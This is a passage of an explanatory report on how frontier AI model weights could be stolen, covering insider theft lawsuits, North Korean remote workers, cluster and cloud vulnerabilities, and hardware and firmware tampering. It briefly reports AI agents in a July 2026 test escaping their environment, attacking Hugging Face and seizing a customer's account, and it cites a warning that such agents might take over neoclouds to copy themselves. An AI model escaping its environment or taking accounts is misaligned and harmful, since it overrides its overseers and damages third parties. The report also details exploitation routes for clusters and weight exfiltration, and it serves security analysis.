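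More recent disputes between AI companies have mostly been civil lawsuits, in which a company may never have to prove its claims. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares, and that he had renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. A judge soon issued a temporary order restricting his work for OpenAI. Judges issue such orders to prevent possible harm while a case continues, so the order didn't establish that Li had taken anything or that OpenAI had received it.

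Another suit, filed by Scale AI in September 2025, targeted its competitor Mercor, the data contractor that was later hacked, and a former Scale employee whom Mercor had hired. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents, including material about Scale's customers, and had tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor before he left. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have the employee destroy the files. These are claims in a lawsuit, but they illustrate how an AI developer's information could leak when staff move between its contractors, even if nobody leaves the developer itself.

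In 2022, Apple sued Rivos, a chip start-up, alleging that it had hired more than 40 former Apple employees and that at least two of them had taken gigabytes of confidential chip designs. The companies reached a settlement in 2024 that let Apple have Rivos' systems examined for Apple's information and have that information removed. Because they settled before trial, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

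Ding's is the only case here, apart from Levandowski's guilty plea, in which a court has established a theft. Companies have good reasons to settle or avoid court. A trial is slow, may require them to explain in detail what was secret, and reveals to customers and investors that somebody got past their security.

### North Korean remote workers

Ding used his own name and had a real career in Silicon Valley. North Korea has placed thousands of programmers in remote jobs under other people's names, mainly to earn money for the government. Most aren't known to have sought secrets, but they get the same access as other employees.

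The worker, who usually lives in China, Russia or North Korea, first needs someone else's identity, which may be stolen from an American or rented from a willing person. The worker then prepares a matching CV and online profiles, applies for remote jobs and interviews for them. A background check may find nothing wrong, because the name, address history and identity number belong to a real person with a clean record.

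Sending the employer's laptop to China would expose the scheme, so the worker gives an American address. A paid helper there receives the laptop, connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. To the employer, the new programmer appears to log in from Arizona. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

The salary goes to an account in the borrowed name or one that a helper controls. The helper keeps a share and the rest moves to North Korea through further accounts or cryptocurrency. US agencies said in 2022 that one such worker could earn more than $300,000 a year, sometimes by holding several jobs at once.

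Some workers also steal. The FBI warned in January 2025 that they had copied companies' source code to their own accounts, and that some had held stolen data and code hostage until the company paid. This often happens after the company has discovered or dismissed the workers, because they no longer have wages to lose.

Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, pleaded guilty in 2025 and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. US prosecutors said her operation had used 68 stolen identities to get workers into 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, roughly what a programmer might earn there in a few months, so the money looks much more like wages than payment for industrial secrets.

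In June 2025 US authorities announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. One accompanying case involved a California defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. Prosecutors alleged that between January and April 2024 a worker abroad logged in to one of the company's laptops and opened technical files, some of them subject to export restrictions on military technology.

KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. KnowBe4 sent him a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as he received it. The company's security staff noticed, contacted him and cut off the laptop the same evening, and KnowBe4 said it had lost no data. He would probably have been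 harder to detect if he had done his job normally for the first few months.

Neither of these companies trains frontier models, but the same methods could work against a developer that hires remotely, and AI has made them easier to use. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to write job applications, pass technical tests and do the jobs, including at very large American technology companies. People who could barely write code or professional English without help were apparently keeping their employers satisfied.

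A worker who only wants wages has a reason to avoid suspicious behaviour. That makes the worker easy to overlook and useful to others in the North Korean government, who could later ask for the worker's access. It isn't publicly known whether they have made such requests at AI developers.

### Why insiders are hard to catch

Theft by an employee can be harder to detect than theft with a stolen password, which looks suspicious when someone uses it from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning. An employee uses their own password and laptop to open documents they are supposed to read, so the theft may differ from ordinary work only in what they intend to do afterwards.

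Large companies also have far more activity than people can review. Google's tool for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to testimony at the Ding trial. If the tool flagged just one event in 10,000, investigators would have 600 alerts a day to examine. Over about a year, Ding's 1,255 documents would have been fewer than one in a million of the events recorded.

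Investigators can do better by combining records. Google had enough information to see that Ding's badge was in California while his laptop was in China. But someone must decide in advance to compare those records, then deal with innocent mismatches, such as an employee on holiday whose colleague has swiped the badge. Each explanation Ding gave was also plausible by itself, because engineers do take notes and think about leaving.

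Security staff depend partly on what employees tell them. Ding signed a statement about deleting files when Google asked him to. Google could later use that promise against him, but signing it didn't remove any files from his computer.

Monitoring can't protect secrets that an employee remembers. Ding copied thousands of pages because the details of a supercomputer are too much to memorise, and prosecutors used the logs of that copying to convict him. An engineer who has learned that a particular method makes training twice as efficient could leave with that knowledge without creating any record. If a rival starts using the method six months later, the old employer can't easily tell whether the engineer revealed it or the rival found it independently.

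Ding's remark that documents are confidential but knowledge isn't is partly right about the law. American employees may take their general skills and experience to a new job, and the industry depends on this. But a specific secret can remain protected even when someone carries it only in memory. It is hard to prove where skill ends and the secret begins, especially when the secret fits in a few sentences and the only evidence of the theft is a conversation that neither participant wants to discuss.

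## How can clouds and training clusters be entered?

Linwei Ding took documents about Google's training clusters. An intruder who gets into a cluster can also reach the model weights. Many developers rent their clusters, so an intruder can get in through a mistake by the cloud company or another of its customers, as well as with a password stolen from the developer.

### What an intruder would find inside

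To train a model, a researcher first connects to a login machine, often with an SSH key, and asks for, say, 512 chips for three days. A program called a scheduler queues the request and starts the job when enough chips are free. The job runs in containers, which keep it apart from other programs on the same machine. It reads training data from storage that all the machines share, and regularly saves a checkpoint there so that a crash doesn't lose days of work. It also sends its settings and results to an experiment tracker, a website where the team compares training runs.

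Customers who rent a cluster also use the cloud provider's control system to order machines, attach disks and decide which of their staff may use them. Someone with an administrator's credential could use that system to copy a disk without logging in to any machine in the cluster.

The table describes a typical rented cluster, though arrangements vary.

| Part | Who usually controls it | Can an intruder read weights there? |
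|---|---|---|
| Login machines | The developer | Often, because researchers can open shared storage from them |
| Scheduler | The developer, or the provider in a managed service | Indirectly, by submitting a job that reads them |
| Containers and chips | The developer runs the job on the provider's machine | Yes, in memory while the job runs |
| Shared storage | The provider owns the disks and the developer sets permissions | Yes, with an account that has permission |
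| Experiment tracker | The developer or an outside company | Only if the team uploads checkpoints, but it holds training methods |
| Cloud control system | The provider, with accounts for the developer's administrators | Indirectly, by granting access to storage |

Cloud providers usually encrypt stored files, which protects the files if someone steals a disk. But the storage system decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it, so encryption doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen such an account. Chips also have to calculate with the decrypted weights, so the weights are unencrypted in memory during training and use unless the developer uses confidential computing.

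The size of a model's weights does little to stop an intruder from sending them out unless the developer limits or watches outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending that over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take almost two days, but a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could do it in 27 minutes.

### Schedulers open to the internet

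Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI jobs over many machines. By default, anyone who can connect to its job interface can submit a program and have Ray run it without a password. The maintainers say this is safe on a closed network, where Ray belongs, so they treat the open access as a feature and have never patched it. The US National Vulnerability Database lists it as a flaw. Many users have put Ray on the open internet despite the maintainers' position.

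In March 2024 the security company Oligo revealed that attackers had been exploiting this in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers had used other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency and stolen passwords and data. Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a larger campaign by different attackers, which may have started in September 2024.

The new attackers used Ray's normal job-placement feature to start their program on every machine in a cluster. They took about 60% of the processing power, so the owner's jobs could continue, and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On November 5, 2025, GitLab removed the account the attackers used to distribute their malware, and the attackers moved to GitHub within days. When GitHub blocked them on November 17, they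 opened another account within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised. The growth is also uncertain, because a caption in their report gives the increase as tenfold, which would mean a starting count of more than 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

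The attackers could easily have reached model weights. Lumelsky and Elbaz found companies' own models on some of the machines, and one server was connected to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. (Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive would expand to petabytes, but that would require compressing the files more than 4,000 times, which isn't realistic for model weights.) The attackers stole database passwords, but the report says only that they could have stolen the models. The attackers seem to have wanted the chips, but a spy with the same access might have copied the archive instead.

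Lumelsky and Elbaz say that many of the exposed servers belong to start-ups and research labs, and they don't name any leading AI developer. A well-run developer would keep its scheduler on an internal network, so an intruder would first have to get onto that network, for example through malware on an engineer's laptop. If the scheduler accepted commands from anyone on the network, the intruder could then use it to run code on the cluster.

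A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud platform, made a similar mistake by publishing a web page that let anyone run code without a password, according to Inc. Russia, which summarised reporting by Reuters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and one of them took over the customer's account and launched part of the attack from there. Modal's chief technology officer said that the agent had gained administrator rights only inside that customer's environment. If so, Modal's separation between customers protected the others.

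### When separation between customers fails

That separation is harder to maintain when customers' jobs run on the same machine. Containers share the machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system or in the tools that set up the containers can let a program escape. A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier because it imitates a whole computer with its own operating system.

The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to Nvidia's GPUs. It has to run outside the container, with high privileges, and work on files that the container's owner may control. In 2024 Wiz found that the toolkit checked a location inside the container and then used it a moment later. A malicious container could change what was there between the two steps, causing the toolkit to give it access to all the files on the host machine. An attacker could then take over the machine. Wiz estimated that over 35%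 of cloud environments were affected.

Wiz reported the flaw on September 1, 2024, and Nvidia released a patch on September 26. The patch was incomplete. According to Wiz's later account, Nvidia needed another release, version 1.17.4, to close both the original flaw and a way around the first patch. Wiz also found several cloud providers where the attack would have worked. At some of them, an attacker could have taken control of an entire cluster shared by several customers.

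Wiz found another flaw in the toolkit the following year. The toolkit starts a helper program outside the container with full rights over the machine, but it let the container's settings influence that program, so a malicious container could make it load the attacker's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warned that one customer could use the flaw to steal or alter the models of everyone else sharing the machine. Nvidia also listed data tampering among the possible results (The Hacker News, 2025), so the flaw could allow sabotage as well as theft.

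These were laboratory demonstrations. Wiz's researchers showed the 2025 attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and earned $30,000 for it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Nvidia published its fix on July 15, 2025, about two months after the contest. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the flaw, in an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. Wiz says that in earlier research it used similar flaws to reach customers' data at two real services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

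The toolkit had another serious flaw in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates its publication to July 1 and rates its severity 8.5 out of 10. As in 2024, the toolkit checked something and then used it after an attacker had time to change it. The flaw affected versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says 1.19.1 contains the fix. Three separate flaws in 22 months suggest that a cloud company should expect more.

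A container escape is only useful against other customers if their data can be reached from the same machine. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. One provider had used vCluster, a product that can give each customer what looks like a private cluster. According to vCluster's response to the test, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), the provider gave every customer a separate control system but ran their jobs on the same machines, against vCluster's advice. A customer who looked only at the control system could easily have thought that no one else was using the machines.

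Security specialists disagree about the remedy. Wiz says cloud companies shouldn't rely on containers alone and should add a stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. But Hedgehog, in its summary of the neocloud test, says virtual machines don't work for GPU clusters either. It argues that to get full speed from the GPUs, a provider has to switch off the hardware that stops devices from reading memory they shouldn't, which leaves the network as the strongest remaining barrier. Hedgehog sells networking for AI clouds, so it benefits from that conclusion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out GPUs in virtual machines, which makes the claim look too sweeping. Customers still have a reason to ask how a provider has set up its virtual machines.

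### Break-ins at GPU clouds and in serving software

Attackers entered several AI cloud platforms in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's Brev service, which gives developers access to GPU machines in the cloud, had unauthorised activity from October 4 to October 20. The intruder may have obtained SSH keys that Brev used to connect customers to their virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. Nvidia replaced the keys and said it had found no sign of misuse. It didn't explain how the intruder got in or whether they had reached customers' data. A customer with a valuable checkpoint on one of those machines would have had to check its own records from all 16 days.

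Attackers can also get in through the software that answers users' questions, because it must keep the model in memory and accept messages from strangers. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program of this kind, to run code on a server belonging to NEAR AI, which sells access to AI models. The attacker could see users' requests while the server was processing them, including requests in a confidential mode, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). From there the attacker reached an older internal system and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also got into 18 AI agents, which ran on an old system without confidential computing.

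NEAR AI pointed out that confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator, but not from a flaw in the software running inside the protected area. The company patched all its servers. It reported exposed requests and account details, not stolen weights. But an attacker able to run code on a server holding a developer's unreleased model could probably read its weights too.

Attackers also target AI gateways for the keys stored in them. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI tools: RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to use, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Wiz saw attackers extract a gateway's master key from the running program and identify the models behind the gateway, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. Keeping a key in memory instead of a file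 may therefore not protect it from someone already on the machine.

No company in these cases has confirmed the theft of a leading developer's weights. Fireworks AI came closest when it said an intruder had reached some customers' incomplete weights.

### Stolen cloud credentials and token jacking

An intruder with a valid credential can enter a cloud without exploiting a flaw in its software. Most documented thieves, including the group that Fireworks AI blamed for its breach, have used stolen credentials for LLMjacking, which means running AI models on someone else's account. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first published cases to mid-2024. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, calls the practice token jacking, where "token" can mean either the stolen key or the pieces of text that AI companies charge for.

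Thieves use programs to test keys quickly. According to Help Net Security, Google's researchers described a group that collected keys from public GitHub pages and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts. Sellers on criminal forums advertise stolen logins together with "checkers", programs that test whether a login still works, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*. In some of Unit 42's cases, somebody was reselling access through a key within minutes of a company accidentally exposing it.

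The resellers run what Unit 42 calls transfer stations. A customer pays the reseller, often anonymously, and sends questions to the reseller's server. The server forwards them to the AI company using one of the reseller's keys, and can switch between them. Many of the advertisements are in Chinese, on marketplaces such as Taobao, and offer models at a fraction of their normal price. Some customers want a discount, while others live where the AI company doesn't offer its service. The reseller can read customers' questions or secretly give them a worse model. Besides using stolen keys, some resellers abuse free trials.

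The owner of the key pays for all this. Okta lists recent losses of $25,000 for a software architect, $600,000 for an AI testing organisation and nearly $1 million for a third victim. The number of requests is a poor guide to the cost. In the theft that supplied the reseller Jet Night, just over 500,000 requests cost nearly $1 million, or almost $2 each. Wiz described two stolen keys that were used to make about 2.5 million requests in total, which cost around $100,000, or about 4 cents each. One was used for 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, about 36 a second.

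This kind of key lets a thief use a model but not download its weights. Unit 42 warns that a state could use transfer stations to train its own models on a rival model's answers, which would copy some of the rival's abilities without the weights. It gives no example of a state doing so.

Losing a developer's cloud account can be much more dangerous. Unit 42 says that thieves can use privileged accounts to create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off logging. Unit 42's head for India told Business Standard that companies often give developers broad permissions and high spending limits to encourage experiments. Google's researchers found an intruder who had created a backdoor account disguised as an internal billing tool. In another intrusion, the attacker searched a company's databases for passwords, then carried out operations in its cloud storage that the researchers linked to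 data theft. If a cloud account at an AI developer can access stored checkpoints, the same methods could expose weights.

Such a theft could be harder to notice than token jacking. A reseller adds thousands of dollars to the victim's bill in a few hours. Copying two terabytes out of a cloud might cost around $200, at roughly ten cents a gigabyte, which would be hard to notice on a large developer's bill. The known cases may be mostly token jacking partly because it is easy to spot.

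### What changes when a developer rents

A developer that owns its cluster decides who enters the building and who can administer the machines, and it shares its hardware with no one else. But it has to hire its own security staff and install every patch itself. It also uses much of the same software as the clouds. For example, if one of its researchers downloaded and ran a malicious container, the Nvidia toolkit flaws would let that container take over the machine.

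Large cloud providers can spread the cost of a big security team over many customers. When one of them patches a flaw in its own systems, it protects all those customers. Large providers can also get time to fix a flaw before its details are published. Wiz, for example, held back the details of the 2024 toolkit flaw for months so that Nvidia and the cloud companies could fix it.

Smaller providers may not have enough staff to secure their systems. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out GPUs. The research firm Omdia studied 50 neoclouds and found that 43% were looking for network engineers and security specialists (BizTechReports, 2026). Omdia described the gaps as urgent, though fast-growing companies are always hiring, so the figure doesn't prove they are insecure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, wrote that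 "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity" and warned that AI agents out of their owners' control might take one over to run more copies of themselves. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reported his warning and listed the protections that two large neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, say they have, which in CoreWeave's case include encryption, container security and controls on who can log in. Such a list doesn't show how well a company has set up its protections, and the provider in the vCluster case had set its own up badly.

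Renting also gives more outsiders some access to the cluster, including the provider's engineers, the technicians who replace broken parts, and sometimes the provider's suppliers. The second break-in at Fireworks AI came through a company that hosted its machines. The provider may also be a competitor. In May 2026, according to Contrary Research, Anthropic announced a deal to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing from xAI, which trains its own models. The deal doesn't mean that xAI can read Anthropic's weights, but Anthropic has to guard against that.

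A developer that uses several clouds may need a copy of its model in each, so adding even a careful provider can increase the total risk that the weights are exposed. As a hypothetical example, suppose each provider has an independent 2% chance per year of a breach serious enough to expose the weights. With five providers, the chance of at least one such breach is almost 10% per year.

A developer can pay for a cluster, or a whole building, that no other customer uses. This removes the risk of another customer breaking out of a container, but an intruder could still get in through the provider's staff or its control system. A flaw in the control system could affect many customers at once. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an intruder who found such a flaw at one of the three might be able to reach both developers.

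## Can the chips, servers and data-centre equipment be trusted?

The security of a developer's software depends on the hardware it runs on, whether the developer rents its cluster or owns it. An altered chip or circuit board could undermine the security of everything that runs on it, and reinstalling the operating system wouldn't fix the problem. But altering hardware is slow and expensive, and it leaves physical evidence that somebody might find.

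### From design to disposal

Many companies help make and handle an AI server. Nvidia designs the GPU using software and ready-made circuit blocks, some of which it buys from other companies, and TSMC manufactures most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. Other companies mount the chips on circuit boards and add processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Shippers, installers, repair technicians and eventually a disposal company handle the finished machine.

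| Stage | What an attacker would need | What tampering could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | An engineer on the design team, or a supplier of circuit blocks or design software | A hidden function in every chip of that design |
| Fabrication | Experts inside the chip factory who can change the pattern it prints | A hidden function, or chips that fail early |
| Assembly | Help inside the factory, and a part that fits the board | An added or swapped part in chosen batches |
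| Firmware | The maker's signing key, its build pipeline or an existing flaw | Control that survives a new operating system |
| Shipping | Knowledge of the delivery, and time alone with it | Changes to one customer's equipment |
| Installation and repair | A technician with access to the room | Copied disks, planted devices or damage |
| Disposal | Access to discarded or returned parts | Data, keys or weights left on old drives |

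Tampering at the design stage takes great skill and reaches the most machines, but it also gives the most people a chance to notice. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny extra circuit of the kind a dishonest factory could add. The circuit stored a little electric charge each time a program repeated an unusual operation and, once full, gave that program control of the processor. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to trigger it.

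A hidden circuit can't steal a model by itself, because it has no internet connection and can't distinguish the model's weights from other data. An attacker would most likely use it to help their software get past the machine's protections. They would then have to send the weights out over the network, as with any other stolen file.

Discarded equipment takes the least skill to exploit. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined a Morgan Stanley business $35 million after the business hired a moving company to dispose of old equipment, although the company had no experience of destroying data. Thousands of devices were resold, some with customers' data still on them. Old, unencrypted disks from a training cluster could expose checkpoints in the same way.

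### Equipment opened in transit

The best-documented case of tampering during shipping involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets and took them to a secret location, where staff installed "beacon implants", repacked the devices and sent them on. A photograph showed people opening a Cisco box.

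According to the newsletter, one implant contacted the NSA only after several months and then let the agency explore the network. A buyer who monitored new equipment only for its first week would have missed that contact.

Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship sensitive customers' equipment to addresses with no obvious connection to them. This makes deliveries harder to identify but doesn't prevent tampering in the factory.

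The newsletter shows that a well-resourced intelligence service could do this routinely, but not that anyone has done it to an AI developer. A modern rack of AI chips can weigh more than a tonne, so a spy might prefer to intercept a network switch, which is easier to move and handles traffic from many servers.

### The small computer that runs the server

An attacker who can't touch the hardware may still be able to change its firmware, which is software stored on a component such as a GPU, network card or disk. Firmware starts before the operating system does. If an attacker replaces it, the machine can stay compromised even after the owner wipes every disk.

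The most powerful firmware in a server usually runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main circuit board with its own processor and usually its own network connection. It stays on while the server is off, as long as the power cable is plugged in. Technicians use it to restart a crashed machine, check its temperature or install a new operating system without walking to the rack, and an intruder who gains access to it can do the same.

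Many server makers use BMC software called MegaRAC, from the American company AMI. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker take control of it without a password. The software could treat a request from the network as if it came from the server it managed, and skip the login. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the severity as 10 out of 10. According to The Hacker News (2025), the affected machines included the HPE Cray XD670, a server built around eight Nvidia GPUs.

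AMI released a fix on March 11, 2025, but server makers had to add it to their own products before customers could install it. Customers then had to take machines out of service, which is costly during a training run. On June 25 CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, and no AI developer has said it was a victim.

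Someone who controls a BMC could install altered firmware, damage parts by raising the voltage, or restart the server endlessly. If many machines share one management network, the intruder may be able to move from one to another. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could stay on a rented server after one customer left and affect the next, even if each customer had the machine to itself.

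Data stolen through the BMC still has to cross a network that somebody can watch, so Eclypsium overstates the problem when it says such an attack leaves network monitoring "blind". Security software on the server is much less likely to help than network monitoring. The attacker also has to reach the BMC first, which is hard if the developer keeps its management network separate from everything else.

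### The Supermicro claims

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had used the BMC in this way. According to its story, they got factories in China to add chips not much bigger than a grain of rice to circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server maker. The chips supposedly tampered with the server's instructions through its BMC and contacted the attackers' computers. Bloomberg said that nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received such servers, and that 17 people had confirmed the tampering.

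Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of its boards, including types sold to companies in the story, and found no malicious hardware. One of the few experts named in the story said he had only explained to the reporters how such an attack might work in theory, and that he was uneasy about how closely the story matched his examples.

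Bloomberg stood by its reporting. In 2021 it published a second article, which named some former officials as sources and said US investigators had been looking into Supermicro products for years. The article also described malicious changes to firmware. Supermicro again denied the claims.

Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, a firmware sample or a laboratory report. This counts heavily against the 2018 version of the story, which alleged physical implants at nearly 30 companies, because a single altered board would have settled the matter. The attack is feasible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of equipment to solder a $2 chip inside a Cisco firewall, and could then take control of the firewall. But his demonstration doesn't make the denials less credible, because the dispute is about whether Chinese agents did this to Supermicro.

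### Chinese parts and cheap sabotage

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, made broader claims about data centres in April 2025. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) summarises three of them. Attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. Chinese-made parts could give China hidden access or a means of sabotage, and operators often have no alternative supplier. Spies could also learn about a model from the power, sound, vibrations or radio signals that the hardware gives off.

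Gladstone redacted the details of the $20,000 attack. Time magazine reported that the attack could supposedly put a $2 billion site out of action for six months to a year, because replacements for some parts take that long to arrive. Gladstone also told Time that it had heard of an attempt to disable a data centre by attacking one component, but did not name the site or the component.

An outsider can't check the price or the method, but the general idea is believable because the cost of destroying a part has little to do with how long it takes to replace. In 2013, unknown gunmen shot at an electrical substation in California, damaging 17 transformers and causing about $15 million in damage. Repairs took almost a month. The utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, so the length of an outage also depends on what spare equipment a site has.

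The claim about hidden access needs different evidence, and there is hardly any in public. China's large share of the market for a component shows that Chinese factories have the opportunity to tamper with it. To show that they have done so, someone would need to find something like an undocumented radio or malicious firmware in a part from an AI data centre. Gladstone's public report doesn't identify any such part. Operators can still reasonably worry about the market share, because a government could delay replacement parts after an attack even if it hadn't tampered with anything.

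In Gladstone's example of an attack using stray signals, the attackers worked out a small model's architecture from its power use. A frontier model spread over thousands of chips would be much harder to attack this way, and learning its architecture would give an attacker far less than obtaining its weights.

### Does the H20 have a backdoor?

Chinese authorities have also raised security concerns about US chips. Nvidia made its H20 chip less powerful so that it could be sold in China under US export rules. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's alleged "backdoor security risks". The regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security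 Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In August, it repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued against adding such controls in future.

The regulator published no test results and did not name the experts. The state news agency, in an account carried by China Daily (2025), mentioned that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Some American researchers had said such functions were feasible, but they were arguing for adding them, which suggests the functions weren't already in use.

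Nvidia's denial is also hard to verify, because outsiders can't inspect the full design of a chip with billions of transistors. But Chinese companies had many H20s to examine, and the regulator had good reason to publicise any backdoor they found. The public evidence still doesn't support the accusation.

### Location checks in exported chips

The Chip Security Act, the American proposal that alarmed the regulator, was introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop smugglers from sending advanced chips to China. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant.

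A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That case is unrelated to the alleged implants of 2018. A June version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted.

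The Chip Security Act gained support in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed for alleged chip smuggling, and the company says it obeys export law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill. Congress hadn't yet passed that bill, so the location requirement was not law.

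#### How a check would work

Exporters could satisfy the law with inspections or sworn statements, but a timed signal gets the most attention. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

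Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 2 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. A chip in Beijing would need at least 40 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, so it couldn't appear to be nearby.

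Smugglers could still disconnect the chip, or try to copy its identity to a machine in the right country. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than checks built into tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

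In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't comment.

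#### Would it add a weakness?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that the same chips would go to American and allied customers, so a hacker who found a flaw in the location feature might learn where sensitive computers are or disrupt them. It adds that the 2025 bill directed officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work, which could lead to a remote off switch. Nvidia compares such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip, and hardly anyone adopted it.

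CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a timed signal needs only a software update and can't read what the chip is computing or turn the chip off. It also says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring one. A company could still add one voluntarily, and Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips should need a licence to operate.

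The two sides are partly discussing different mechanisms. An off switch would be a serious danger to a developer, because anyone who stole control of it could stop a training run or a whole service. A location check reveals much less, but it needs a program on the server that answers outside messages, and any such program can have flaws or receive a tampered update.

Nvidia has started requiring a program like this before the law does. On November 30, 2026, it said neoclouds outside the United States must install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The part that runs on the servers is open-source and only reads data, which it sends to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Open-source code and read-only access are sensible precautions, but a developer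 that rents chips abroad still has one more dependency that an attacker could tamper with.

### Computing on a machine you don't trust

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer use a server without trusting everyone who runs it. The processor isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. Nvidia's version extends this protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware also encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

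A developer can use attestation to check whether to trust a particular machine. When the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the software in it and signs a report of the result with a secret key. The GPU also produces a signed report. The developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only if both reports are correct.

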